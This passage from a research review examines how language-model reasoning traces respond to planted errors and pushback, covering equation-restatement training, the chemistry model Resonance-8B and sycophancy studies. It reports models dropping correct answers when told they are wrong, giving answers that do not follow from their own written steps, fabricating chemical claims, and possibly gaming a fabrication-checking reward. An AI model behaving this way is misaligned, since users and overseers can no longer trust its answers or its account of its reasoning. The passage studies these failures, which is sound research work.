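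This fits the idea that doubt helps models recover, but the paraphrase changed more than the amount of doubt. It also made the trace read like an ordinary worked solution, and a model that continues in that style may do less reasoning. A more direct test appended the word "Wait" after each change and let the model continue. On the logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 points after an early off-topic step, three points after an early paraphrase, and about one point after an early wrong step. Most models already recovered from a wrong step, which left little room for improvement. Still, there is much stronger evidence that doubt helps a model return to the problem after going off topic than that it helps the model correct errors.

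Recovery also makes traces longer. In every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus, inserting a wrong step lengthened the traces by 9–32%, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened them by 53–665%. The smallest model had the largest increase in both cases. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times its original length even after a correct step was inserted, so its extra text came from the interruption rather than from any damage. Checking only final answers misses these increases. They could occur often in models that use outside tools, because tool output may contain irrelevant text.

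### Training a model to restate its progress

The nine models were already trained, so this experiment can't show what kind of training makes a trace matter. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, varied the training. They fine-tuned several copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations, each on 50,000 examples. All but one learned to write a trace, and these copies differed in how often the trace restated the equation: after every *k* operations, with *k* from 1 to 7, or never (*k* = ∞).

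Take the equation −4(2*x* + 13) + 10 = −122. With no restatement, the trace is just a list of operations: subtract 10 from both sides, divide both sides by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. The answer is 10. With *k* = 1, the model writes the new equation after each operation:

−4(2*x* + 13) = −132

2*x* + 13 = 33

2*x* = 20

*x* = 10

At test time, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one. In their example, they inserted "add 5 to both sides" after the first step. This changed the equation to −4(2*x* + 13) + 5 = −127, which still has the solution *x* = 10. The *k* = 1 model wrote out this equation, subtracted 5 to get back to −132, and solved the rest as before.

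A model that never restates the equation has to keep track of the extra 5 and undo it. If it continues with its original list, the operations lead to *x* − 0.625 = 9.375, which still has to be solved for *x*. If the model writes this list and then answers 10, its answer is correct but doesn't follow from its steps.

The models differed enormously even without any interference.

| Training | Accuracy, undisturbed | Correct answers with wrong steps, undisturbed | Correct answers with wrong steps, disturbed |
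|---|---|---|---|
| Equation restated after every operation (*k* = 1) | 0.973 | None | At most 3% |
| Equation never restated (*k* = ∞) | 0.587 | 16.6% | Up to 35% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 0.564 | – | – |

Listing the operations without the equations barely helped, since the copy trained to answer straight away did about as well. The results hardly changed when the researchers gave each model the same total amount of text, which left the *k* = 1 model with only 24,536 examples, so the advantage of *k* = 1 doesn't come from its longer examples.

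When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced, the order reversed, with the *k* = 1 model giving 190 correct answers and the *k* = ∞ model giving 428. Only about 65 of the 190 came from traces with at least one replaced operation, compared with about 340 of the 428. A simple robustness test would therefore make the *k* = ∞ model look like the better reasoner, even though its traces are nearly useless.

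The *k* = 1 model is fragile because its later steps depend heavily on what it has already written. If it miswrites the equation after an unfamiliar operation, its next steps solve the wrong equation. Nadgir and colleagues found that as *k* grew, a model that had written a wrong equation became more likely to return to the right one later. This happened because the later equation depended less on the wrong one, so it isn't evidence of error correction. The test may also be harsher on a model that repairs its trace, since each repair adds an operation that could be randomly replaced.

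### Why short-range steps are easy to learn

Nadgir and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to how much of the preceding text each step depends on. If a trace contains the current equation, the model can choose the next operation from that equation alone. Otherwise, the model has to work out the equation from the original question and every operation since.

Steps of the first kind can be learned once and reused. Suppose a problem has 20 stages with two possible states at each, and every state can lead to either state at the next stage. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible routes, but only 19 × 4 = 76 single moves between neighbouring stages. A model that has learned all 76 moves can follow any route, including ones it never trained on.

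The paper proves a bound on how many examples this requires. If *E* is the number of distinct moves and the training examples are routes drawn at random, the average number of examples needed before their moves make up all but a fraction *ε* of the routes is at most

*E* / *ε*

In the 20-stage problem, 76 / 0.05 = 1,520 examples are enough, on average, to supply every move in 95% of the million routes. A model that had to learn each route as a whole would need to see every one of those routes. Nadgir and colleagues represent the moves as a de Bruijn graph, a network in which each point is a short run of text and each link adds one token. They prove that in some large networks of this kind, short routes contain all the moves needed for much longer ones.

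The bound concerns which moves appear in the training data, and a real model might still fail to learn them. The researchers tested this by training small models from scratch on artificial routes. The number of examples the models needed grew in proportion to the number of moves, and some learned over 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. The models needed many more examples when the researchers disguised the states by relabelling the tokens differently at different positions, although the underlying structure was the same, which suggests that the state has to be visible in the text.

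The equation models behaved as the theory predicts. The *k* = 1 model's accuracy stayed nearly level up to 12 operations, the most in its training examples, and dropped substantially only after that. The accuracy of models that rarely restated the equation fell quickly as problems got longer.

Results on a second task suggest that the benefit depends more on what the trace contains than on its length. The same small model answered questions about where characters in a story believe objects are. When it restated each character's situation and beliefs after every event, it scored 0.866. When it narrated every event at similar length without keeping track of the overall situation, it scored 0.438. With only the key sentences in its trace, it scored 0.694, using a median of 38 tokens compared with 852 for the full tracking.

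It is less clear whether large reasoning models work this way in science. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B use only the question and the most recent part of their own trace, about a tenth of the average trace length. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80% of its accuracy and the smaller one 65%. For the smaller model, that works out to about 39% of questions correct, where guessing would give 25%. Its science reasoning seems either to depend more on much earlier parts of the trace than its arithmetic does, or to restate them less often.

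### Repaired or ignored?

A model whose answer survives a damaged trace may have repaired the damage or ignored the trace. Von Recum and colleagues mostly favour repair, and the traces that object to a false statement support them. But they scored recovery by the final answer alone, and they used only problems that the model had already solved. They also had one model take over another's damaged trace at the 30% point, and the results suggest that the earlier text matters little. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own trace and on 67.1% when it continued one by the far stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% even when it continued the small model's trace. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model finished the trace, as it would if that model were largely solving the problem itself.

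The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when the trace stays wrong but the answer is right. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this is common. For problems from two mathematics sets, they had GPT-5 write the start of a trace that ended in an arithmetic mistake, then let four reasoning models continue from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept the error throughout its trace, concluding that 10 eggs were left and that Janet makes $20. Then, in its answer, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave $18.

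On GSM8K with planted errors, the three R1 models gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace in 42.7% of cases. Without planted errors, every model gave a right answer after a wrong trace in under 2% of cases.

The R1 models seem much less likely to express doubt here than in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, where doubt spiked after most of the changes. Part of the difference may come from the planted text, which GPT-5 wrote without any hint of a mistake. Models that continue from a confident paraphrase also tend to express little doubt. Some of the recoveries counted by von Recum and colleagues may also have been silent.

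Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. They considered whether the models had memorised the answers, but the effect also appeared on new, non-public problems. To test whether the models were ignoring the trace, they hid the question, leaving the damaged trace as the only source of information. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still recovered silently in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% when it had the question.

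This shows that the model can extract the right answer from a damaged trace, but not that it does so when the question is available. The trace about Janet's ducks still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the price, so a model can redo the calculation from those numbers without detecting that 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong. In another version, the researchers ended the trace immediately after the planted error. The silent recovery rate rose to 80.1%, as one would expect if the model solves the problem in its answer.

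They also computed the average difference between a model's internal vectors when it answered correctly after a damaged trace and when it answered correctly after a sound one. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's vectors raised its accuracy on the damaged GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Subtracting it usually hurt accuracy on undamaged problems too, but by less. Something in the models therefore responds to the damage and affects recovery. But the difference also made words such as "Wait" and "However" more likely, so it may have worked by prompting the model to check its work in writing. If so, the result is weak evidence that the silent recoveries involve detecting the error.

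### Measurements that separate the two

The easiest check is to have the model answer without any trace. If it scores much lower that way than it does with a damaged trace, it must be getting something from the text that remains. Nadgir and colleagues came close to this check with the separate copy they trained to answer straight away. That copy did almost as well as the *k* = ∞ model, which suggests that damaging the *k* = ∞ model's trace could not have lowered its score much.

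Researchers can also check the steps that follow the damage. A model that has repaired an inserted operation must undo it in a later step. Nadgir and colleagues also considered that the model might skip the inserted operation or proceed as if the correct one were in its place. They rescored the traces under each assumption, and neither score followed the pattern of the final answers. The *k* = ∞ models were therefore not reasoning soundly around the inserted operation. This check works only if the model writes steps that a program can follow, and it cannot detect a correction that the model doesn't write down.

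A swap is more informative because a model that uses the swapped content should give a particular new answer. Nadgir and colleagues gave each model a correct partial trace, then inserted an equation from a different problem. Models that often restated the inserted equation tended to solve it, which shows that their later steps depended on it. Liang and Pan ran a similar test on internal vectors, exchanging stored results between two arithmetic problems. Following the inserted equation is a failure if the goal is to answer the original question, so a swap measures whether a model depends on the trace, which can be true whether or not the model is able to correct it.

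Trace lengths also suggest that the models didn't usually start again from scratch after an error. Averaged over the nine models, a wrong step at the 90% point lengthened the traces by 68%, and a correct one by 49%. The error itself therefore added about a fifth of the original length, less than one would expect from a full restart.

In chemistry, the draft SMILES in Chem-R's traces resemble the restated equations. Corrupting these drafts spoiled more answers than corrupting the names of functional groups did. A researcher could also train a model to write the current molecule after each step of a synthesis, then replace one of these molecules with one from another synthesis. If the final product follows from the replacement, the model depends on its trace. If the model writes that the replacement is wrong and restores the right molecule, it has openly corrected the error. If it continues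 from the wrong molecule and still gives the original product, the researcher should hide the question and run the test again. Open corrections may be uncommon in specialist models. Resonance-8B, the smaller reaction-prediction model that Aneesh and colleagues trained, rarely backtracks.

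## A reaction-prediction model tested after each stage of its training

Resonance-8B rarely backtracks, apparently because it was trained on text that contains little backtracking. Aneesh and colleagues could trace this to the training text because they tested the model after each of three training stages. At each stage they also asked it to think longer, sampled it repeatedly and told it that its answers were wrong. The task was always forward reaction prediction on USPTO-50k, with 40,000 reactions for training and 5,000 for testing.

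### Three stages of training

The researchers built Resonance-8B from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight general model with about 8 billion parameters, and Resonance-27B from the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. In the first stage, distillation, the teacher model Kimi K3 received each training reaction with its recorded product and wrote an explanation of the reaction type, the bonds that break and form, the mechanism and each reagent's role. The two Resonance models learned to write this explanation and then the product.

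The second stage was self-training, with eight attempts at each training reaction. After the researchers removed overlong traces, the 8B model had 47,492 correct attempts to train on, covering 19,668 reactions. The other half of the training reactions had no usable correct attempts, so they were not used in this stage.

The third stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The model attempted each reaction 16 times. If it had both succeeded and failed, the researchers paired a random success with the failure whose product most resembled the right one, which gave 28,747 pairs. Training then reduces

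loss = −log σ(*β*[log(*p*₊/*q*₊) − log(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model now assigns to the correct and incorrect responses, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities that the stage-two model assigned to them. The constant *β* is 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the correct response gains probability relative to the incorrect one. That can happen even if both become less likely, so the loss includes a second term that falls as the correct response becomes more likely.

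| Model | Before training | After teacher traces | After its own correct answers | After preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance-8B | 1.2% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Resonance-27B | 26.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

Formatting errors don't fully explain Qwen3-8B's score of 1.2%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, 89% of its finished responses had the right format, but only 2% of its answers were correct, and more than half of the valid ones copied the starting material. After the first stage of training, the model succeeded often enough for the second stage to build on. When the researchers skipped the second stage and trained directly on preference pairs, the 8B model reached only 37.1%.

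After the first stage, Resonance-27B scored higher than its teacher, Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% when it had to predict the products itself. Training on the same traces brought the 8B model to only 31.0%, so the traces were not what limited the smaller model. Part of the 27B model's improvement came from shorter reasoning. Before training, it finished reasoning within 16,384 tokens on only 40.8% of the test reactions, and it was right on 54.2% of those. After the first stage, it got 85.8% of its attempts at the training reactions right, compared with 16.6% for the 8B model. That probably left the 27B model little to learn from, which would explain why the later stages added no measurable improvement.

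### New ability or greater reliability?

Aneesh and colleagues sampled nine answers per test reaction to test whether the 8B model's gains in the second and third stages came from learning to solve new reactions or from becoming more reliable on reactions it could already solve some of the time.

| Resonance-8B | After stage one | After stage two | After stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 28.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
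| Most common of nine answers correct | 46.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| At least one of nine answers correct | 63.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |

Between the first and last stages, single-answer accuracy rose by 12.9 points, but the share of reactions solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4.1 points. The most common of nine answers from the stage-one model was also more accurate than a single answer from the stage-three model. The researchers conclude that self-training mostly sharpened the model, meaning it shifted probability towards answers the model could already produce.

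Even the 4.1 points may not represent new abilities. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a certain reaction on each attempt, it will solve that reaction at least once in nine attempts about 17% of the time. If training raises the per-attempt chance to 10%, that figure becomes 61%, even though the model could already solve the reaction. On the other hand, 4.1 is a net figure, so the model may have started solving some reactions and stopped solving others.

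Heterocycle formation, in which a reaction builds a ring containing an atom other than carbon, shows the limits of sharpening. At every stage, the 8B model solved at most 1.9% of these reactions, even with nine attempts, so there were almost no correct answers to reinforce. The 27B model solved 42.7% of them after training on the same teacher traces.

Sharpening is still useful, because a chemist who receives nine different products can't tell which one is right. But it is weak evidence about whether the model reasons, because training on successes would reinforce both sound chemical reasoning and any pattern that happened to give the right answer.

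### Asking the model to think harder

A model that reasons should benefit from more time to reason, at least on problems it sometimes gets wrong. The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first told the model to commit to its first well-supported conclusion, the second to consider at least two possible products, and the third to work "carefully and at length". None improved accuracy at any stage. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 0.14, and the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

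The instruction to think more did produce longer traces, averaging 651 tokens after stage one, compared with 488 without it. Some of the losses at that stage came from answers in an unreadable format. When the researchers counted only readable answers, the instruction raised stage-one accuracy by 1.15 points. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the instruction also changed which answers were readable, and no similar gain appeared at the later stages.

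To measure reconsideration, the researchers counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Qwen3-8B used at least one in every trace. Only 10.6% of the training traces from the teacher, Kimi K3, contained one, and after learning from them the student used one in 12.6% of its traces. After the later stages, the share was still only 14.6%. The teacher may have rarely backtracked because it had been given the product, or because its instructions asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. The experiment can't separate these causes.

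More backtracking would not necessarily help. Qwen3-8B backtracked constantly and almost never got the product right. After stage one of training, asking Resonance-8B to consider alternatives raised its use of backtracking phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens but did not measurably improve its accuracy. These phrases are only a surface sign of backtracking, and Aneesh and colleagues haven't checked the count against human judgments.

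They also compared the molecules written at different points in each trace. Only 7–11% of traces contained two or more different molecules besides the starting materials. Most changes were between two molecules that weren't the recorded product, though some of these molecules were legitimate intermediates in a mechanism. Changes involving the recorded product were more often to it than away from it.

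### Telling the model that it is wrong

In the pushback test, the researchers sent the model's first answer back to it with one of five messages, regardless of whether the answer was right. One message was a neutral request for a review, and the table shows how the other four changed accuracy compared with it.

| Message | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "there may be an issue with it" | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
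| "Your answer above is incorrect." | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |
| "An evaluator marked the answer above as incorrect." | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| "Your answer above is correct." | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Mentioning an evaluator made little difference. The table below breaks the losses down into flip rates. Each cell gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong, followed by the percentage of initially wrong answers that became correct.

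| Condition | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 5.7 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 1.1 | 3.6 / 1.8 |
| Told wrong | 31.0 / 6.3 | 21.5 / 6.0 | 32.3 / 6.4 |
| Fresh resample | 41.8 / 17.2 | 28.0 / 17.7 | 25.1 / 17.4 |

At stage three, the model's first answer was right 41.6% of the time. The formula that combines flip rates into a new accuracy gives:

told wrong: 0.416 × (1 − 0.323) + 0.584 × 0.064 = 0.319

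neutral review: 0.416 × (1 − 0.036) + 0.584 × 0.018 = 0.412

The difference matches the measured loss of 9.2 points to within rounding.

Aneesh and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to negative feedback grows with training. They argue that the larger loss at stage three isn't due only to the model having more correct answers to lose, because the loss also grew as a share of accuracy, from 13% at stage one to 22%. But a more accurate model also has fewer wrong answers to correct, which makes the net loss larger even as a share of accuracy. At the stage-one flip rates, a model with 41.6% accuracy would have lost 7.6 points. Most of the increase from 3.7 to 9.2 points therefore comes from the model's higher accuracy.

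The change between stages two and three is harder to explain away. The model lost 32.3% of its correct answers at stage three, up from 21.5% at stage two. If the stage-two rates had held, the loss at stage three would have been only 4.8 points. So training on the model's own correct answers seems to have made it steadier, and training on the preference pairs seems to have undone this.

At the first two stages, the model loses fewer correct answers when it is told that it is wrong than when it is simply asked the question again (the fresh resample). It loses more only at the third stage. Many of the answers it changes under pushback are therefore ones it would not reliably have given twice.

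Even so, pushback did more harm than a resample at every stage, because a resample corrected about 17% of wrong answers and pushback only about 6%. A model that accepted the message and reasoned well from it would rule out its first answer and look for another. It would lose every correct answer, but it should correct more than 17% of the wrong ones because it would not try the same product again. A model that ignored the message would behave as it does after the neutral review. Resonance-8B kept about two-thirds of its correct answers and rarely corrected its wrong ones, which fits neither pattern.

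At stage three, eight new samples included a correct product for about 45% of the reactions that the model first got wrong, but when the model was told it was wrong, it corrected its answer for 6.4% of them.

### Limits of the pushback test

The model received its earlier answer but not its reasoning trace, because the standard format for Qwen3 conversations removes earlier traces. After the statement "Your answer above is incorrect", the message asked the model to find where its reasoning had gone wrong. The model had to construct a new argument about the reaction, so the test is a poor measure of whether it can find a mistake in its own work.

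The two messages also differ in more than the claim that the answer is wrong. The neutral one explicitly allows the model to keep its answer, while the negative one asks for the correct product, and that request may explain some of the abandoned answers. Telling the model that its answer is wrong but inviting it to defend that answer would help separate the effect of the claim from that of the request.

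The researchers ran these tests only on the 8B model, so the results don't show whether the far more accurate 27B model would keep its answers. They also trained each configuration only once. Their significance tests account for chance variation in the choice of reactions and in sampling, but retraining with a different random seed might not reproduce the rise in lost answers at stage three.

### Scoring rules and missing reagents

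The 42.8% also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer. The program accepts the last marked answer anywhere in the response, even if the model never wrote the marker that ends its reasoning. Under a stricter rule that reads only the text after that marker, the 8B model scores 26.2%, 34.5% and 34.9% after its three training stages. Preference training then adds only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The stage-three model never wrote the marker in 18.5% of responses, compared with 10.5% at stage two.

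The lenient rule is the better measure of chemistry, since a correct answer in the wrong place is still correct. Comparing the two rules shows that the third stage improved the predicted products but made the format worse, so software that expects a properly closed response would get no clear benefit from that stage. The trained 27B model scores the same under both rules.

Missing reagents affect the comparison between students and teacher even more. The prompts list no reagent for 450 of the 457 reductions, all 55 oxidations and 702 of the 824 deprotections. Kimi K3 got 2.6% of the reductions right, and in 413 of its 445 errors it returned one of the input molecules, in effect answering that no reaction occurs. GPT-6 Astra did the same in 440 of its 445 errors. The 8B model scored 43.8% on reductions at stage three.

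A chemist given a single molecule and no reagents might well say that nothing happens. It is still fair to count that answer as an error insofar as the prompt asks for a product, and Claude Opus 5 got 41.1% of the reductions right, also without training on the dataset. But the students had 40,000 examples from which to learn the dataset's convention that a molecule listed alone is about to be reduced, oxidised or deprotected.

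These three classes account for about 15 of the 21.6 points by which Resonance-27B beat its teacher, Kimi K3, after stage one. On the other 3,664 reactions, the scores work out to roughly 82% for Resonance-27B and 73% for Kimi K3, a lead of about 9 points. Resonance-8B scores about 39% on those reactions at stage three, so it trails Kimi K3 by about 34 points there, compared with 14.6 points overall (42.8% against 57.4%).

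### Sycophancy in science and medicine

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, and Aneesh and colleagues use the term for Resonance-8B's behavior. Rates in other studies vary widely. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) challenged five open-weight models with false medical claims. The models reversed 7.0% of their correct answers overall, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.4% to 14.1%. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) describes a tutoring benchmark in which chemistry had the highest rate of any subject, at 17.5%, and biology the lowest, at 10.4%.

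The most relevant comparison is with Qwen3-8B, the model Resonance-8B started from. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With only 96 tokens to respond, the model lost 13.0% of its correct answers and corrected 21.8% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, it lost 12.6% and corrected 43.1%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

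Short replies can't explain the result for Resonance-8B, which could write up to 8,192 tokens. Lee's questions had four options, which is a more important difference. A model that dropped a wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time. Reaction prediction has no options to choose from, so the model has to construct another product.

Lee also derives a break-even point from the flip rates. In the notation used here, pushback raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *c*). For Resonance-8B at stage three, this is 0.064/(0.064 + 0.323), or about 17%. The model's initial accuracy was 41.6%, so pushback was bound to lower it.

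The wording of the follow-up also matters. One standard message in SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark, ends with a demand for a concise response, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares it with versions that omit the demand. Many tests also have the user suggest a particular wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the objection from the suggested answer and reports that, for short factual questions, the suggestion accounts for almost all of the effect on the model's answers. Resonance-8B received no suggestion and still changed nearly a third of its correct answers.

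### A failure of reasoning or of social behaviour?

A person may give in to an objection out of politeness, or because they are unsure and assume the other person knows better. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to seven models in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*. They sampled each model's answer to a question up to 100 times, then suggested a different option. On medical diagnosis questions, the models switched 39.6% of the time on average when their earlier answers had varied, and 29.0% when they had all been the same. Uncertainty therefore makes models more likely to yield, but they often yield without any measurable uncertainty.

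Models also yield more often on harder questions. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) waited until a model had answered correctly, then told it that a wrong option was correct. Qwen2.5-32B switched in 14.7% of cases on school science questions and 95.1% on graduate-level ones, while GPT-4.1 switched in 2.9% and 58.5%. Politeness alone probably doesn't explain the switching, since it should depend little on how hard the science is.

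The resamples allow a similar check on Resonance-8B, because frequent changes of answer when a question is asked again indicate uncertainty. From stage one to stage two, the share of correct answers lost in a resample fell from 41.8% to 28.0%. The share lost to pushback also fell, which reduced uncertainty can explain. From stage two to stage three, the model lost far more correct answers to pushback even though it lost slightly fewer in a resample, so uncertainty cannot explain that increase.

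Other results are hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge or skill. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the models' instructions in half of their tests, and the models still gave in 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% without it. The models also gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%), although a physician's opinion is some evidence about a medical question.

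In engineering, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models correct solutions to problems about the forces in a truss, each from a student who insisted that the solution was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected 1.6–50.0% of these solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions. When a student asked neutrally about work that contained an error, every model found the error at least 90% of the time. The models could evidently check such work, and the student's insistence seems to have interfered. But the study did not include neutral questions about correct work, so some models may be too ready to find fault. The student also cited a professor and an answer key, which a sensible tutor would take seriously.

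More reflection doesn't always help a model keep its answer under pressure. Ping and colleagues found that models gave in less than 2% of the time when little of their reasoning was about their own earlier answer, and about 77% of the time when more than 40% of it was. Resonance-8B showed a similar pattern, using at least eight times as many backtracking phrases after being told it was wrong as it did by default. Neither result proves that reflection causes models to give in, since a model that is about to change its answer may write about doing so. Huang and Zhang (2026) report in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that under pressure on arithmetic problems, one model worked out the answer again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written working. The two models could have the same flip rate despite this difference.

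Sycophancy is commonly explained as something models learn from human ratings, because people prefer responses that agree with them. Resonance-8B can't have learned it that way in its three stages of training, because a program chose the preferred responses by their correctness. The behaviour may come from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions in conversation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training and found that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons.

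Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3, one of the same models, abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after, although the training pairs contained no open examples of giving in. The increase was large when the preferred responses came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, and when the researchers swapped the two, the rate fell to 0.6%. This mechanism doesn't fit Resonance-8B, because the same model wrote both responses in every pair. The rise at its third stage remains unexplained, and because it comes from a single training run, it may not be a general effect of the method.

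The two halves of Resonance-8B's flip table probably have different causes. Dropping a correct answer because a message calls it wrong resembles compliance with an instruction, particularly at stage three, when the model had become more consistent on its own. Failing to find the right product after a wrong answer is a failure of reasoning. A model trained only to keep its answers when challenged would preserve its correct ones but fix even fewer of its wrong ones.

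A researcher could test this by replacing the empty objection with a chemical one. For the amide formation in Kimi K3's flawed trace, the researcher could tell the model that the ring nitrogen is not the one that attacks. A model that used this information would correct an answer that joined the acid to the ring nitrogen and keep an answer that was already right, while one that only complied with criticism would tend to change both.

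## Training methods meant to make scientific reasoning more robust

In the later stages of Resonance-8B's training, a program scored each response only on its final product. The model's weaknesses may therefore come from what the training rewarded rather than from the model's narrowness itself. Other researchers have tried rewarding truthful reasoning traces, correct intermediate steps, or answers that depend on the molecule.

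These training methods usually improve whatever they reward. A model trained on one perturbation may have learned to handle only that one, so a convincing test has to measure something the training didn't reward or use perturbations it didn't include.

### Paying for a truthful trace

Li and colleagues, who corrupted Chem-R's reasoning traces, trained Chem-R-Faithful to avoid fabricated claims by using this reward:

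reward = 0.1*F* + 0.4*cA* + 0.4(1 − *H*/100) + 0.2*G*

*F* scores the format and *A* scores the answer. The factor *c* is 1 if the checking program finds no fabricated claim in the trace and 0 otherwise, so an answer gets no credit for correctness when the trace contains a fabrication. *H* is an overall error score from 0 to 100 that covers both the trace and the answer. *G* ranges from 0 to 2 and rewards naming real functional groups, up to five of them. Without *G*, a model could satisfy the checker by making no claims.

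If a trace names three real groups and one invented one, and the answer is exactly right, the response still loses the 0.4 for its answer. *G* is 2 × 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.9, whereas it would be 1.2 without the invented group.

After the model was trained on 80,000 examples, none from the test sets, the share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%. Depending on the type of task, 84% to 91% of traces now contained no fabricated claims. Li and colleagues found no measurable loss of performance on the tasks, and the traces stayed about as long as before. Training a model on chemistry evidently does not have to lead to a high rate of fabrication.

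However, the same program supplied the reward and measured this improvement. Because that program accepts any group in the model's own answer, a model can avoid fabrication by choosing an answer first and then describing it. The complete answer appeared within the trace in 22% of responses, up from 14%, which is some sign of this shortcut, and Li and colleagues suggest that the reward may have encouraged it. They also trained the model only once.

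The corruption tests are more independent, because the reward did not involve them. Corrupting the draft structures made nearly three times as large a share of correct answers wrong as in Chem-R, which suggests that the answers had come to depend much more on those drafts. The share also rose where the trace had only partial drafts, from 11.5% to 34.6%, so the effect isn't just due to copying a complete answer written early. But the answers depended less than before on the claims about functional groups, which the reward had made more truthful. A chemist who reads the prose of Chem-R-Faithful will find fewer false statements in it, but has no more reason to think that those statements produced the answer.

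### Rewarding each step of a mechanism

A program that checks functional groups can't verify that the right atom attacks. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a general model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write a reaction as a series of elementary steps, each ending in a molecule that a program can check. The model first learned from 3,650 worked examples written by a teacher model, which had the full mechanism in its prompt but had to write as though it were predicting each step.

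The next stage was reinforcement learning on 2,000 reactions. Each step scored 1 for the right molecule, 0.1 for a wrong but valid one and 0 for anything else, and the reward was the average over the steps. A model that gives three wrong but valid intermediates and then the right product for a four-step reaction earns (3 × 0.1 + 1)/4 = 0.325, whereas a reward based only on the product would give it 1.

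For the test, the researchers turned a Japanese workbook on reaction mechanisms into FukuyamaBench, a set of 319 problems. Set A is basic, Set B is roughly graduate level and Set C comes from research laboratories. The table gives the percentage of problems the model got right on a single attempt, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of steps.

| Task | Training | Set A | Set B | Set C |
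|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict all intermediates and the product | Before | 6.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| | After | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Predict the intermediates, given the product | Before | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | After | 10.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Predict only the next step | Before | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| | After | 8.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

Set A has 78 problems, so the gain on the full task is about one problem, and on the two harder sets the trained model did worse than before. It improved on single steps in all three sets, which suggests that it learned some local chemistry but couldn't reliably chain the steps together. Part of that improvement may be due to format. Before training, the model did worse when it was given the product than when it had to predict it, even though the extra information should help. On a separate set of reactions, 28.7% of the SMILES strings it wrote were valid before training and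 88.6% were valid after.

Pericyclic reactions, in which several bonds change at once around a ring, are the clearest example of unfamiliar chemistry. They make up less than 0.1% of the reactions in the main training source. To add more examples, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to generate 882 pericyclic and radical reactions. The trained model still got none of the benchmark's 139 pericyclic checkpoints right, even with eight attempts at each problem. The added examples may have been too few or too similar.

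None of the benchmark problems occurred in training, and most of the training reactions came from other sources, so the test data were independent. However, the reward and the benchmark both compare intermediates with a reference, so the measure was not independent of the training. Dang and colleagues write that their training turns a superficial pattern matcher into a reasoner. The results on Sets B and C are hard to reconcile with this claim, and the benchmark doesn't include edited reactions that would test it directly.

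### Supplying similar molecules

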